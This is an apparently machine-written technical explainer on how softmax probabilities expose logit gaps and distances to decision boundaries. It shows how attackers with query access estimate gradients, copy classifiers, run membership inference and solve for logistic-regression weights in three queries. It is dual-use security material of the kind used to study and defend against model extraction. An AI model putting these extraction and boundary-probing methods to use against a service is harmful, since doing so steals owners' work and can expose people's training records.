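# How softmax probabilities reveal distance to decision boundaries, and how attackers use this to copy models

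## Softmax, decision boundaries and what a prediction service returns

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers use softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into one probability per class, and many commercial services return these probabilities to the user. The probabilities show which class the model ranks highest and how close each of the others came. Someone who can only send inputs and read the outputs can use this extra information to copy the model or to work out whether a particular example was in its training data.

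### From scores to probabilities

Write $x$ for an input and $K$ for the number of classes. The network computes $K$ real numbers from $x$, one for each class. These raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the logits. They can be negative, they need not add up to anything in particular, and the class with the highest logit is the model's label for $x$. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which makes all the values positive and makes them sum to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wrote the function with an adjustable positive number $T$, the temperature:

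$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Normally $T$ is 1. Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and ship, and its logits for a photograph are (4, 3, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7. Dividing each by the sum gives the probability vector (0.721, 0.265, 0.013). The label is cat, with dog a fairly strong second.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of (14, 13, 10) give the same result as (4, 3, 0), because the extra factor of $e^{10}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling them to (8, 6, 0) gives (0.881, 0.119, 0.0003), which is much more uneven but has the same label. Temperature rescales the logits in this way, by dividing them by $T$. At $T = 2$, (4, 3, 0) becomes (2, 1.5, 0), and the probabilities flatten to (0.574, 0.348,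 0.078). Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together and lowering it spreads them apart, but their ranking stays the same at every temperature.

Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities in a softmax output carry useful information. A network will hardly ever label a picture of a BMW as a garbage truck, but it is far less likely still to label it as a carrot. Similarly, for one handwritten 2, a network may rate a 3 as a one-in-a-million possibility and a 7 as one in a billion, and for another handwritten 2 it may do the reverse. It classifies both images as a 2 with near certainty, and only the tiny probabilities show that the first resembles a 3 and the second a 7. Hinton and colleagues wanted this information in order to train a small network on the outputs of a large one, a technique they named distillation. They used their own large network, but the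 technique does not require owning it.

### Where the label changes

As an input changes gradually, its logits change too, and at some point a different class may take the lead. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where this happens. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, give the formal condition: a point lies on the boundary if its two largest logits coincide. For a particular pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the boundary between them consists of the inputs where

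$$z_i(x) = z_j(x) \ge z_k(x) \quad \text{for every other class } k.$$

If someone retouched the photograph until its logits were (3.5, 3.5, 0), it would be on the boundary between cat and dog, with a probability of about 0.493 for each and 0.015 for ship. An image is on a decision boundary only if two or more classes tie for the highest logit. At (4, 1, 1), dog and ship tie, but the label is cat, and a small enough change to the image doesn't change the label.

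With two classes, the decision boundary lies where both probabilities equal one half. With $K$ classes, the probability at a boundary is not fixed, because the classes tied for the highest probability can each have any value from $1/K$ to one half. The highest probability therefore has to be compared with the second highest. A probability of 0.4 is a narrow lead if the second highest is 0.39, but a comfortable one if ten other classes have 0.06 each.

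*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes informally that if several classes receive high probabilities, the image might lie close to a decision boundary between them. These probabilities don't guarantee that it does, because the distance also depends on how quickly the logits change as the input changes.

### Five forms of answer

How much of this a caller sees depends on the interface. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of output. For the photograph with logits (4, 3, 0) they look like this:

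| Form of answer | What the caller receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | cat |
| Label and its score | cat 0.721 |
| Top-k output, here with k = 2 | cat 0.721, dog 0.265 |
| Full probability vector | cat 0.721, dog 0.265, ship 0.013 |
| Raw logits | cat 4, dog 3, ship 0 |

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) uses the same five levels and ranks the label as leaking the least and the raw logits as leaking the most. Some levels add much more information than others. With three classes, a caller who receives "cat 0.721" knows that the other two share 0.279, so the runner-up could have anything from about 0.14 to nearly 0.279. If the service returns the top two scores, the caller sees the runner-up's score and can find the third by subtraction. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the top five scores leave the other 995 unknown except for their sum. Going from the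 full probability vector to the logits adds little, because the ratios of the probabilities already fix the differences between the logits at a known temperature. An owner who returns every probability at full precision but withholds the logits therefore hides only the common offset that cancels in softmax.

Papers do not always make these distinctions carefully. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts the outputs into three types: labels; probabilities, confidence scores, soft labels and logits; and gradient-based explanations, which highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction. Grouping logits with probabilities is convenient for comparing attacks that train a copy, but less so for attacks that solve for a model's weights, because these may assume that the attacker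 reads logits as 64-bit numbers.

Many prediction services have long returned more than a label. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined five machine-learning services and found that all but PredictionIO returned confidence values along with the label. The other four were Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML. Amazon still returns a full vector of scores for at least one task. According to the AWS reference page *DetectSentiment*, this operation in the text-analysis service Comprehend labels a text as positive, negative, neutral or mixed and returns a score for all four. In the documented response to "Today is my birthday, I am so happy.", the positive score is 0.9869875907897949, and the other three scores have at least as many decimal places.

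Other interfaces let the caller choose what the service returns. In Hugging Face's *Text Classification* interface, one parameter limits the answer to the k most probable classes. Another determines whether the service applies softmax, sigmoid (which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1) or no function to the scores. A single interface can therefore correspond to several rows of the table.

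### The attacker's position

Model extraction means building a copy of a target model from its responses to queries. Liu and colleagues trace the earliest work to 1991, and Tramèr and colleagues applied it to commercial prediction services in 2016. An attacker on such a service can choose the inputs and read what the interface returns, but cannot inspect the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as a black-box attack and considers such attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

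Beyond that, assumptions vary about what attackers know, including whether they know the target's architecture. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), attackers can range from knowing nothing about the training data to having similar datasets from the same domain. The survey also includes attackers who measure a system's timing or power consumption, which requires more than query access.

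The attacker's main constraint is the query budget, the number of inputs they can send. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed the market, Google had set a minimum price of 50 US cents per 1,000 queries for models that their owners rented out, so a million queries would have cost at least 500 dollars. Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) rightly argues that a reported success rate cannot be interpreted without that number. Answers that carry more information reduce the cost of copying a model because the attacker needs fewer queries.

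Training a network takes expensive data, computation and expertise, and a copy lets someone else use the result without paying for it. Someone with a copy of a spam or fraud filter can also use it to search for inputs that evade the original, and a copy of a model trained on personal records can help expose those records. NIST describes model extraction as often a step toward other attacks.

### Three goals for a copy

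What counts as a successful copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues separate three goals: accuracy on the task, fidelity to the target, and functional equivalence. Let $f(x)$ be the target's label for an input, $\hat f(x)$ the copy's label, and $y$ the correct one. On $N$ test inputs, the first two are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{n : \hat f(x_n) = y_n\}}{N}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\#\{n : \hat f(x_n) = f(x_n)\}}{N},$$

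where $x_n$ is the $n$-th test input, $y_n$ is its correct label, and $\#$ stands for the number of test inputs that satisfy the equation in braces.

A copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the target can differ when the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. A copy that reproduces all its answers, including the errors, has 100 per cent fidelity but 90 per cent accuracy. A second copy that labels every image correctly is more accurate, but its fidelity is only 90 per cent. A third copy might match the target's accuracy but make its ten mistakes on different images, so that it agrees with the target on just 80. Someone who wants a free image classifier should prefer the second copy, but someone who plans to craft inputs that fool the target needs the first, because a copy helps with that only where it behaves as the target does.

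Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. A copy may agree with the target on ordinary photographs but disagree on random noise or on images an attacker has altered to lie near a decision boundary. Functional equivalence instead requires the copy to give the same answer as the target on every possible input.

An attacker cannot determine a network's original weights from its answers to queries. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Doubling the weights and bias that feed such a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it does not change the network's function. At best, the attacker can recover a network that behaves identically to the original.

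For Liu and colleagues, "the same answer" means the same raw output. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains that an attacker who sees only labels cannot meet that standard, because adding a common function to all the logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes no label. For example, the logits (4, 3, 0), (14, 13, 10) and (8, 6, 0) all yield "cat". A full probability vector would reveal the multiplication but not the addition. The paper therefore measures success by label agreement under a specified distribution of inputs, which is in effect fidelity.

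In the worst case, no method can extract a functionally equivalent copy in a practical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks whose output differs from zero on so small a fraction of the input space that finding that region can take a number of queries exponential in the network's width. They also proved that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard when the weights of both are known. NIST cites their work for a somewhat different claim, that functionally equivalent extraction is itself NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. Neither result rules out extracting the networks that people actually train, but an attacker has to assume something about the target to do it efficiently.

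### Membership inference

Attackers can also use the same query access for membership inference, in which they already hold an example and use the model's answers to judge whether it was in the training set. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class this as a model-to-data attack and extraction as a model-to-model attack. The two can be combined, because an attacker with a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence can study the copy without querying the target again. This is one reason why Jagielski and colleagues consider fidelity often at least as important as accuracy.

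Revealing whether someone's record was in the training set can be harmful, depending on what the set contains. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

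## How distances to class boundaries follow from the probabilities

Anyone who receives a full probability vector can work out the difference between any two logits with a division and a logarithm. All the probabilities in a softmax output share one denominator, and it cancels when the caller divides one probability by another. At temperature 1,

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_j}} = e^{z_i - z_j}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = z_i - z_j.$$

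The right-hand side is the logit gap between classes $i$ and $j$. For the photograph with probabilities (0.721, 0.265, 0.013) for cat, dog and ship, the ratio of cat to dog is about 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1.00. The ratio of cat to ship is about 55.5, and its logarithm is 4.02. The true gaps were 1 and 4, and the small error in the second comes from rounding the probability of ship to three decimals.

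### What the gaps contain and what they leave out

A vector of $K$ probabilities determines $K-1$ independent gaps. The gaps between the top class and each of the others are enough, because the rest follow by subtraction. For example, if cat leads dog by 1 and ship by 4, then dog leads ship by 3. With ten classes, nine gaps determine the gaps for all 45 pairs. A label gives only the signs of the top class's gaps. A caller who receives the label "cat" learns that cat is ahead of dog and ship, but not by how much, or whether dog is ahead of ship.

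Partial answers fall in between. A top-k output gives $k-1$ gaps exactly, and for every class below the cut it gives a limit, since that class cannot have a higher probability than the last one on the list. If the service returns only the winning probability $p$, the top-two gap is smallest when the runner-up holds all the remaining probability and largest when the other classes share it equally:

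$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\le\; \text{top-two gap} \;\le\; \log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

If a model with three classes returns only "cat 0.721", the gap lies between 0.95 and 1.64. With 1,000 classes, the gap could be as large as 7.86 for the same score. With two classes, the upper and lower limits are equal, so a single score gives the gap exactly.

The full probability vector omits more than the common shift of the logits. From the vector for one input, the caller can tell that the dog logit is 1 below the cat logit, but not which pixels to change to close the gap. The vector also doesn't determine the model's scale, meaning how far the logits move when the input moves by one unit. The more slowly the logits change with the input, the farther an input with a gap of 1 is from a tie.

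### Exact distances in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where the vector $w_i$ holds the weights for class $i$. The gap between two classes is then linear as well:

$$z_i(x) - z_j(x) = (w_i - w_j)\cdot x + (b_i - b_j).$$

Adding a change $\delta$ to the input changes the gap by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\delta$. To produce a tie, this amount has to cancel the gap. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points straight along $w_i - w_j$, with the sign that shrinks the gap, has the greatest effect, and it closes the gap at a rate of $\|w_i - w_j\|$ per unit of distance. If $i$ is ahead of $j$, the shortest change that makes them tie therefore has length

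$$d_{ij}(x) = \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|}.$$

The distance is a fraction whose numerator comes from the probabilities and whose denominator comes from the weights. With two classes, every input has the same denominator, so ranking inputs by their winning probability ranks them exactly by distance. For a two-class logistic model, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022) give the distance as $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)/\|w\|$ in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* and conclude that confidence and distance carry the same information in this case. If $\|w\| = 2$, a probability of 0.9 puts the input 1.10 from the boundary, and 0.99 puts it 2.30 away.

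With more classes each pair has its own denominator, and the ranking can change. Suppose that the classifier of the photograph is linear, that $\|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}\| = 0.5$ and that $\|w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{ship}}\| = 4$. The gap to dog is 1 and the gap to ship is 4. The distances are then

$$d_{\text{cat,dog}} = \frac{1}{0.5} = 2, \qquad d_{\text{cat,ship}} = \frac{4}{4} = 1.$$

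Ship has a probability of only 0.013, but its boundary with cat is half as far away as the boundary between dog and cat. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would have picked dog as the class with the nearest boundary.

The distance to a tie isn't always the distance to the other class. For example, suppose the input has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, both zero at the photograph, and the logits are 4 for cat, $3 + 0.5a$ for dog and $3.2a + 2.4b$ for ship. The dog and ship weights then differ from the cat weights by the required 0.5 and 4.

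| Position (a, b) | Distance from the photograph | Cat | Dog | Ship | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | cat |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 | cat and ship tie |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | ship |
| (2, −1) | 2.24 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all three tie |

Cat and dog tie at (2, 0), as the formula predicts, but ship is more probable than both, so the point is not on a decision boundary between them. The region labelled dog comes closest to the photograph at (2, −1), a distance of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. In general, $d_{ij}$ is a lower limit on the distance to the region of class $j$, and the true distance can be larger because of a third class.

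The smallest of the $K-1$ distances does not have this problem. If some other class had overtaken cat before the nearest tie, that class's own tie with cat would have been nearer still, which is a contradiction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe the geometry. The region where a linear classifier gives one label is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and the shortest way out leads straight to the closest face. So for a linear model, the exact distance out of the winning region is

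$$d(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|},$$

where $i$ is the winning class. If all the weight differences happen to have the same norm, the runner-up is always the nearest rival and the top-two gap is proportional to this distance. Otherwise the caller needs the norms too.

### First-order estimates for deep networks

The logits of a deep network are not linear in the input, so no single weight vector belongs to a class. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the distance to the tie between two classes in the same way, as the length of the smallest change that makes their scores equal, but note that computing it exactly is intractable for such networks. They replace each logit by its tangent at $x$, which turns the problem back into the linear one. The gradient of the gap, a vector of its slopes along every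 input coordinate, takes the place of the weight difference:

$$\tilde d_{ij}(x) = \frac{|z_i(x) - z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|}.$$

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same Euclidean formula from the plane tangent to the boundary. The formula also works for other distance measures. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, often measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel. With that measure, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute slopes.

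Elsayed and colleagues used the estimate in training. Their loss function penalises a network whenever an example's estimated distance falls short of a target, either at the input or at intermediate layers. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with 80 per cent of the training labels scrambled, a network trained this way reached 96.4 per cent accuracy, against 93.9 per cent for standard training. Accuracy on adversarial examples also rose, by up to 21 percentage points on MNIST and 14 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. This is indirect evidence for the formula, because raising the estimated distance would not have made the networks harder to fool if the estimate had little relation to the real distance. Training with this loss function took 20 to 60 per cent longer.

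The owner of a network can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with query access has to estimate it, and the log-ratio identity makes this possible. Write $g(x) = \log\big(p_i(x)/p_j(x)\big)$ for the gap that the caller reads off the answer. Changing coordinate $k$ by a small step $h$ and querying again gives the slope along that coordinate:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{g(x + h e_k) - g(x)}{h},$$

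where $e_k$ is 1 in coordinate $k$ and 0 elsewhere. In the two-coordinate example, a query at (0.1, 0) returns a cat–ship gap of 3.68, and a query at (0, 0.1) returns 3.76. The slopes are −3.2 and −2.4, so the gradient has norm 4 and the estimated distance is 4/4 = 1. The attacker has found the correct distance with three queries and no knowledge of the weights.

Estimating the gradient at an input with $n$ coordinates takes $n+1$ queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. At Google's former minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the gradient would have cost about 1.50 dollars for the first and 75 dollars for the second. The same queries give the gradient for every pair of classes, since each full probability vector contains all the gaps.

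To save queries, the attacker can add random noise to the whole input, record how the probabilities change, and repeat this with many noise patterns. Averaging the patterns, each weighted by the change it caused, gives a direction roughly along the gradient. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), which presents a method for fooling image classifiers, compares several ways of estimating a gradient from the probabilities returned for noisy copies of a point on a boundary. All of these methods need probabilities reported to enough digits, because a small step changes them only slightly.

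Log-ratios of the probabilities are better suited to measuring distance than the probabilities themselves. Softmax outputs saturate quickly away from a boundary, as *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out. With two classes, a logit gap of 10 gives the top class a probability of 0.99995, and a gap of 20 gives it 0.999999998. That probability barely changes, but the other class's probability falls from about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and its natural logarithm falls from about −10 to −20. The same paper also treats boundary distance as proportional to the largest logit. This can't be exactly right, because adding 10 to every logit raises the largest one without moving any boundary.

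Saturation also shrinks the gradient of the training loss. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that, in networks trained long past their best test performance, this gradient nearly vanishes at points far from the boundary and is often computed as zero. The usual loss weights each logit's slope by the difference between the predicted probability and the target, which shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain. The slope of the log-ratio has no such weights, so a caller can still measure it if the service returns the tiny probabilities without rounding them to zero.

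### How far off the estimate can be

The first-order estimate assumes that the gap keeps falling at its initial rate all the way to the boundary. If the gap falls more slowly as it nears the boundary, the estimate is too small, even when the boundary is perfectly flat. For example, if the gap equals $t^3$, where $t$ is the distance from a flat boundary, its slope is $3t^2$, so the formula gives $t^3/(3t^2) = t/3$, a third of the true distance.

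Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured such errors directly. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers to describe each image instead of raw pixels. For each image, they searched for the closest point where the two softmax outputs were equal. The search could have missed the closest point, but different optimisation programs almost always agreed.

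For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the first-order formula gave about half the true distance. For images farther away, it underestimated the distance more, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. The gradient's direction was more useful than its length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary moved each image in that direction until the label changed, the distance was on average only 1.06 times the shortest distance to a boundary. But for 7 per cent of the images, this path left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary. An attacker can use the same procedure by estimating the gradient from log-ratios and then querying along the line. The network was small and had smooth activation functions, so the exact factors may not carry over to large image classifiers.

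*DeepFool*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, deals with the same error by repeating the estimate. It linearises the network at the input, steps to the nearest estimated tie, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because the final point has a different label, its distance from the start is an upper limit on the boundary distance. The average change was only 0.19 per cent of the image's norm for GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and 20 per cent for a small network for handwritten digits.

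A theorem in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) explains why the error grows with distance. The paper is about telling people how to change an application so that an automated decision goes their way, which is also a question of reaching a boundary. Let $\tilde d$ be the first-order distance and $d$ the true one. If the curvature of the score stays below $M$ nearby and its gradient never gets shorter than $m$, then

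$$|d - \tilde d| \le \frac{M \tilde d^{\,2}}{2m}.$$

Doubling the estimated distance quadruples the possible error. The theorem also requires that the boundary be reachable through a region where the gradient stays away from zero, which the paper calls a strong assumption. A caller who sees only probabilities cannot easily check whether it holds.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examined two image-classifier architectures on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. It compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther from the images and made them flatter, while architecture and test accuracy had much less effect. Linear estimates suit flatter boundaries better, but the $t^3$ example shows that flatness alone doesn't make the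 gap fall evenly.

Paiton and colleagues also looked for the boundary in up to 50 further directions, all at right angles to the first and to one another. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly across these directions, so the nearest boundary point is not an isolated weak spot. In practice, a roughly estimated gradient can therefore still lead to a nearby boundary point, though perhaps not the nearest one.

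### A distance within which the label cannot change

Sometimes a guaranteed minimum is more useful than an estimate. Suppose that within some radius $r$ of the input, no gap between the winner and another class changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Such an $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. A gap of size $g$ then needs a change of at least $g/L$ to close. Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves this for the smallest gap: the label stays the same under every change shorter than both $r$ and

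$$\frac{\text{top-two gap}}{L}.$$

The divisor depends on what $L$ limits. If it limits how fast each logit can change, the winning logit can fall by $L$ per unit of distance while its rival rises by $L$, so the safe distance is $g/(2L)$. If it limits how fast the whole logit vector can move, measured by Euclidean length, the safe distance is $g/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derive the second distance from the more general result that a label can change only if the top-two gap is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the logits' movement.

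The guaranteed distance can be much smaller than the real one. In the linear example, the smallest gap is 1 and the steepest gap changes by 4 per unit, so the guaranteed distance is 0.25, while the real distance is 1. They differ because the bound divides the smallest gap by the steepest slope, and here these belong to different classes.

Finding $L$ is a harder problem for an attacker. The largest slope seen in a set of queries may be smaller than the true maximum, and dividing by too small an $L$ overestimates the distance. Even with access to the weights, computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard. The Lipschitz bound helps explain why large gaps should go with large distances, but it is a poor tool for measuring those distances from outside the model.

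Kalita and Singh avoided the need for $L$ when the changes to an image are mild, everyday ones. They rotated a set of images slightly, blurred them, compressed them, added noise, and altered their brightness and contrast, and recorded how far the logits moved each time. They used these movements to set a threshold for the gap between the top two logits. An image above the threshold should keep its label under all six changes, and they chose in advance a limit on the probability that an image exceeds the threshold but still changes label. The limit held in all 84 runs. A caller without raw logits could use the same rule, since subtracting the average from all the logits removes the unknown shift and leaves every gap unchanged. But the rule covers only changes like those used to set the threshold, so it gives no protection against a change designed to reach the boundary.

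### Does a larger gap mean a more distant boundary?

For many purposes an attacker only needs to know which of two inputs is closer to a boundary, not the distances in absolute units. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if sorting inputs by their top-two gap gives the same order as sorting them by boundary distance. They tested this on publicly available image classifiers, nearly all of them from a standard collection of adversarially trained models. They measured the distances with an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so these too are upper limits on the true distances.

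They compared the two orderings with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the gap puts a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the right order.

| Dataset and measure of distance | Models | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change to a pixel | 19 | 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 models; 0.28 and 0.43 for the others |
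| CIFAR-100, largest change to a pixel | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, largest change to a pixel | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

For 30 of the 32 models in the first two rows, the gap orders between 84 and 93 per cent of pairs correctly, which is accurate enough to pick out vulnerable images. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the gap could separate vulnerable images, whose predicted class an attack could change by altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, from safe ones. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen safe one. The AUROC was at least 0.929 for each of the 30 models.

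The two exceptions are models from Ding and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, both trained with methods that work directly on distances in the input space. With $\tau = 0.28$ for the first model, the gap orders only 64 per cent of pairs correctly, and the AUROC drops to 0.675. Two models are too few to conclude that pushing boundaries away image by image breaks the link with the logits, and a model that Ding and colleagues trained for Euclidean distance reached $\tau = 0.66$.

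The failures must come from the earlier layers, which turn the input into features, because accounting for the last layer's weights helps little. A deep classifier ends in a linear step, so the formula for linear models gives the exact distance to a tie, measured in the features that enter that step. When Ngnawé and colleagues used this distance instead of the raw gap, $\tau$ rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 in one model and from 0.43 to 0.45 in the other. They hypothesize that the gap works where the earlier layers preserve relative distances, at least in directions that lead towards the boundary.

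A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that inputs with larger gaps are farther from a boundary, because it limits how large a gap can be near a boundary but not how small it can be far from one. Suppose $L = 1$, and one input is at distance 1 with a gap of 0.9 while another is at distance 2 with a gap of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, since neither gap exceeds the distance, but the closer input has the larger gap.

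A second small network, trained to predict distances from the features, improved the weak models to 0.57 and 0.62, but a caller who sees only probabilities can't access those features.

Gaps rank inputs well within one of these models, but they can't be compared across models. Ngnawé and colleagues found the gap below which 95 per cent of the vulnerable images fell, using the same limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10 this threshold was 1.20 for one model and 11.04 for another, though both were fairly margin-consistent ($\tau$ of 0.82 and 0.75). To convert gaps into distances, an attacker would first need to measure some real distances on the target, for example by searching for the point where the label changes.

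A larger uncertainty is whether these results apply to classifiers trained in the usual way, as a commercial service's might be. The study used adversarially trained models because, without that training, nearly every image lies so close to a boundary that the researchers doubted the distances would mean much.

Other research uses the link without testing it. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) sorts records into bands of confidence and assumes that higher confidence means greater distance. Ye and colleagues instead calculate a confidence score from an estimated distance, arguing that a linear model can stand in for a deep one near the data. They cite a theorem that a neural network can take any desired values on a finite set of points. This is weak support because the theorem doesn't constrain what the network does between those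 points, where the boundaries lie.

### Confidence without distance

A model can become more confident without any boundary moving. Doubling every logit, or halving the temperature, raises the probability of cat from 0.721 to 0.881 but does not change which inputs produce ties. The gap and its gradient both double, so their ratio stays the same. Judging distance by confidence alone would therefore be misleading, but also estimating the gradient avoids this error.

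Training can produce this effect on its own. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, observe that once a network classifies an example correctly, it can keep lowering the standard training loss towards zero by enlarging its logits, without moving the boundary further from the example. They measured the effective margin, which is the logit gap divided by the norm of its gradient. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the usual penalty on large weights tenfold raised the average effective margin on test images from 0.23 to 0.30, while accuracy fell from 83.0 to 82.1 per cent. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can thus differ in how far their boundaries lie from the data. Liu and Chan describe the effective margin as the actual distance to the boundary, but for the piecewise-linear networks they consider,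 this holds only if the nearest boundary point lies in the same linear region as the input.

Deliberately altered inputs are a more serious counterexample. Kalita and Singh attacked images with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel and tested whether the highest probability could distinguish them from clean images. Its AUROC was 0.37, where guessing would give 0.5, so the altered images tended to receive higher confidence. When such an attack succeeds, a boundary lies between the original and the altered image, so the altered image is within 2/255 per pixel of that boundary. The model can still give its answer a high probability, because the logits change so steeply in the chosen direction that a tiny step is enough to cross the boundary and produce a large logit gap on the other side.

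Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input $x$, a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident in some class as one multiplies $x$ by ever larger numbers. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, in each of them. Large enough multiples of $x$ all lie in a single region, where every gap between logits grows or shrinks at a constant rate. One class's logit therefore exceeds all the others by an ever larger amount, and its probability approaches 1. This requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that region, and identical weights would hardly ever occur in a normally trained network.

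A large gap still means a distant boundary in this case. A ReLU network has a largest slope, so the bound $g/L$ applies everywhere. As the gap grows in proportion to the multiplier, the distance to the nearest boundary must grow at least as fast. However, high confidence doesn't show that the model has seen something similar. An attacker who sends meaningless inputs may get top probabilities as high as those for real photographs.

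Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows the growth of the gaps between them but does not stop it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the model by adding an extra class, whose probability eventually dominates those of the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

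## Solving for a model's parameters from its probabilities

An attacker can estimate the gradient of a logit gap at one input with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of input coordinates. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so these queries recover the whole model. The attacker can then calculate the distance from any input to any boundary without querying the service again. Recovering a deep network takes far more queries and a different method, though that method also estimates slopes from small differences between outputs.

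### Three queries for three parameters

Logistic regression is a linear classifier with two classes. It has one weight for each feature of the input, collected in a vector $w$, and a constant $b$. It gives the first class the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the left side of the second equation, the log-odds, from the service's answer. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown $w$ and $b$. Suppose a model with two features has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, and the attacker sends three queries:

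| Query | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | $b = 0.50$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | $w_1 + b = 2.50$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | $w_2 + b = -0.50$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. Because the probabilities have only three decimals, the attacker would actually get 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498.

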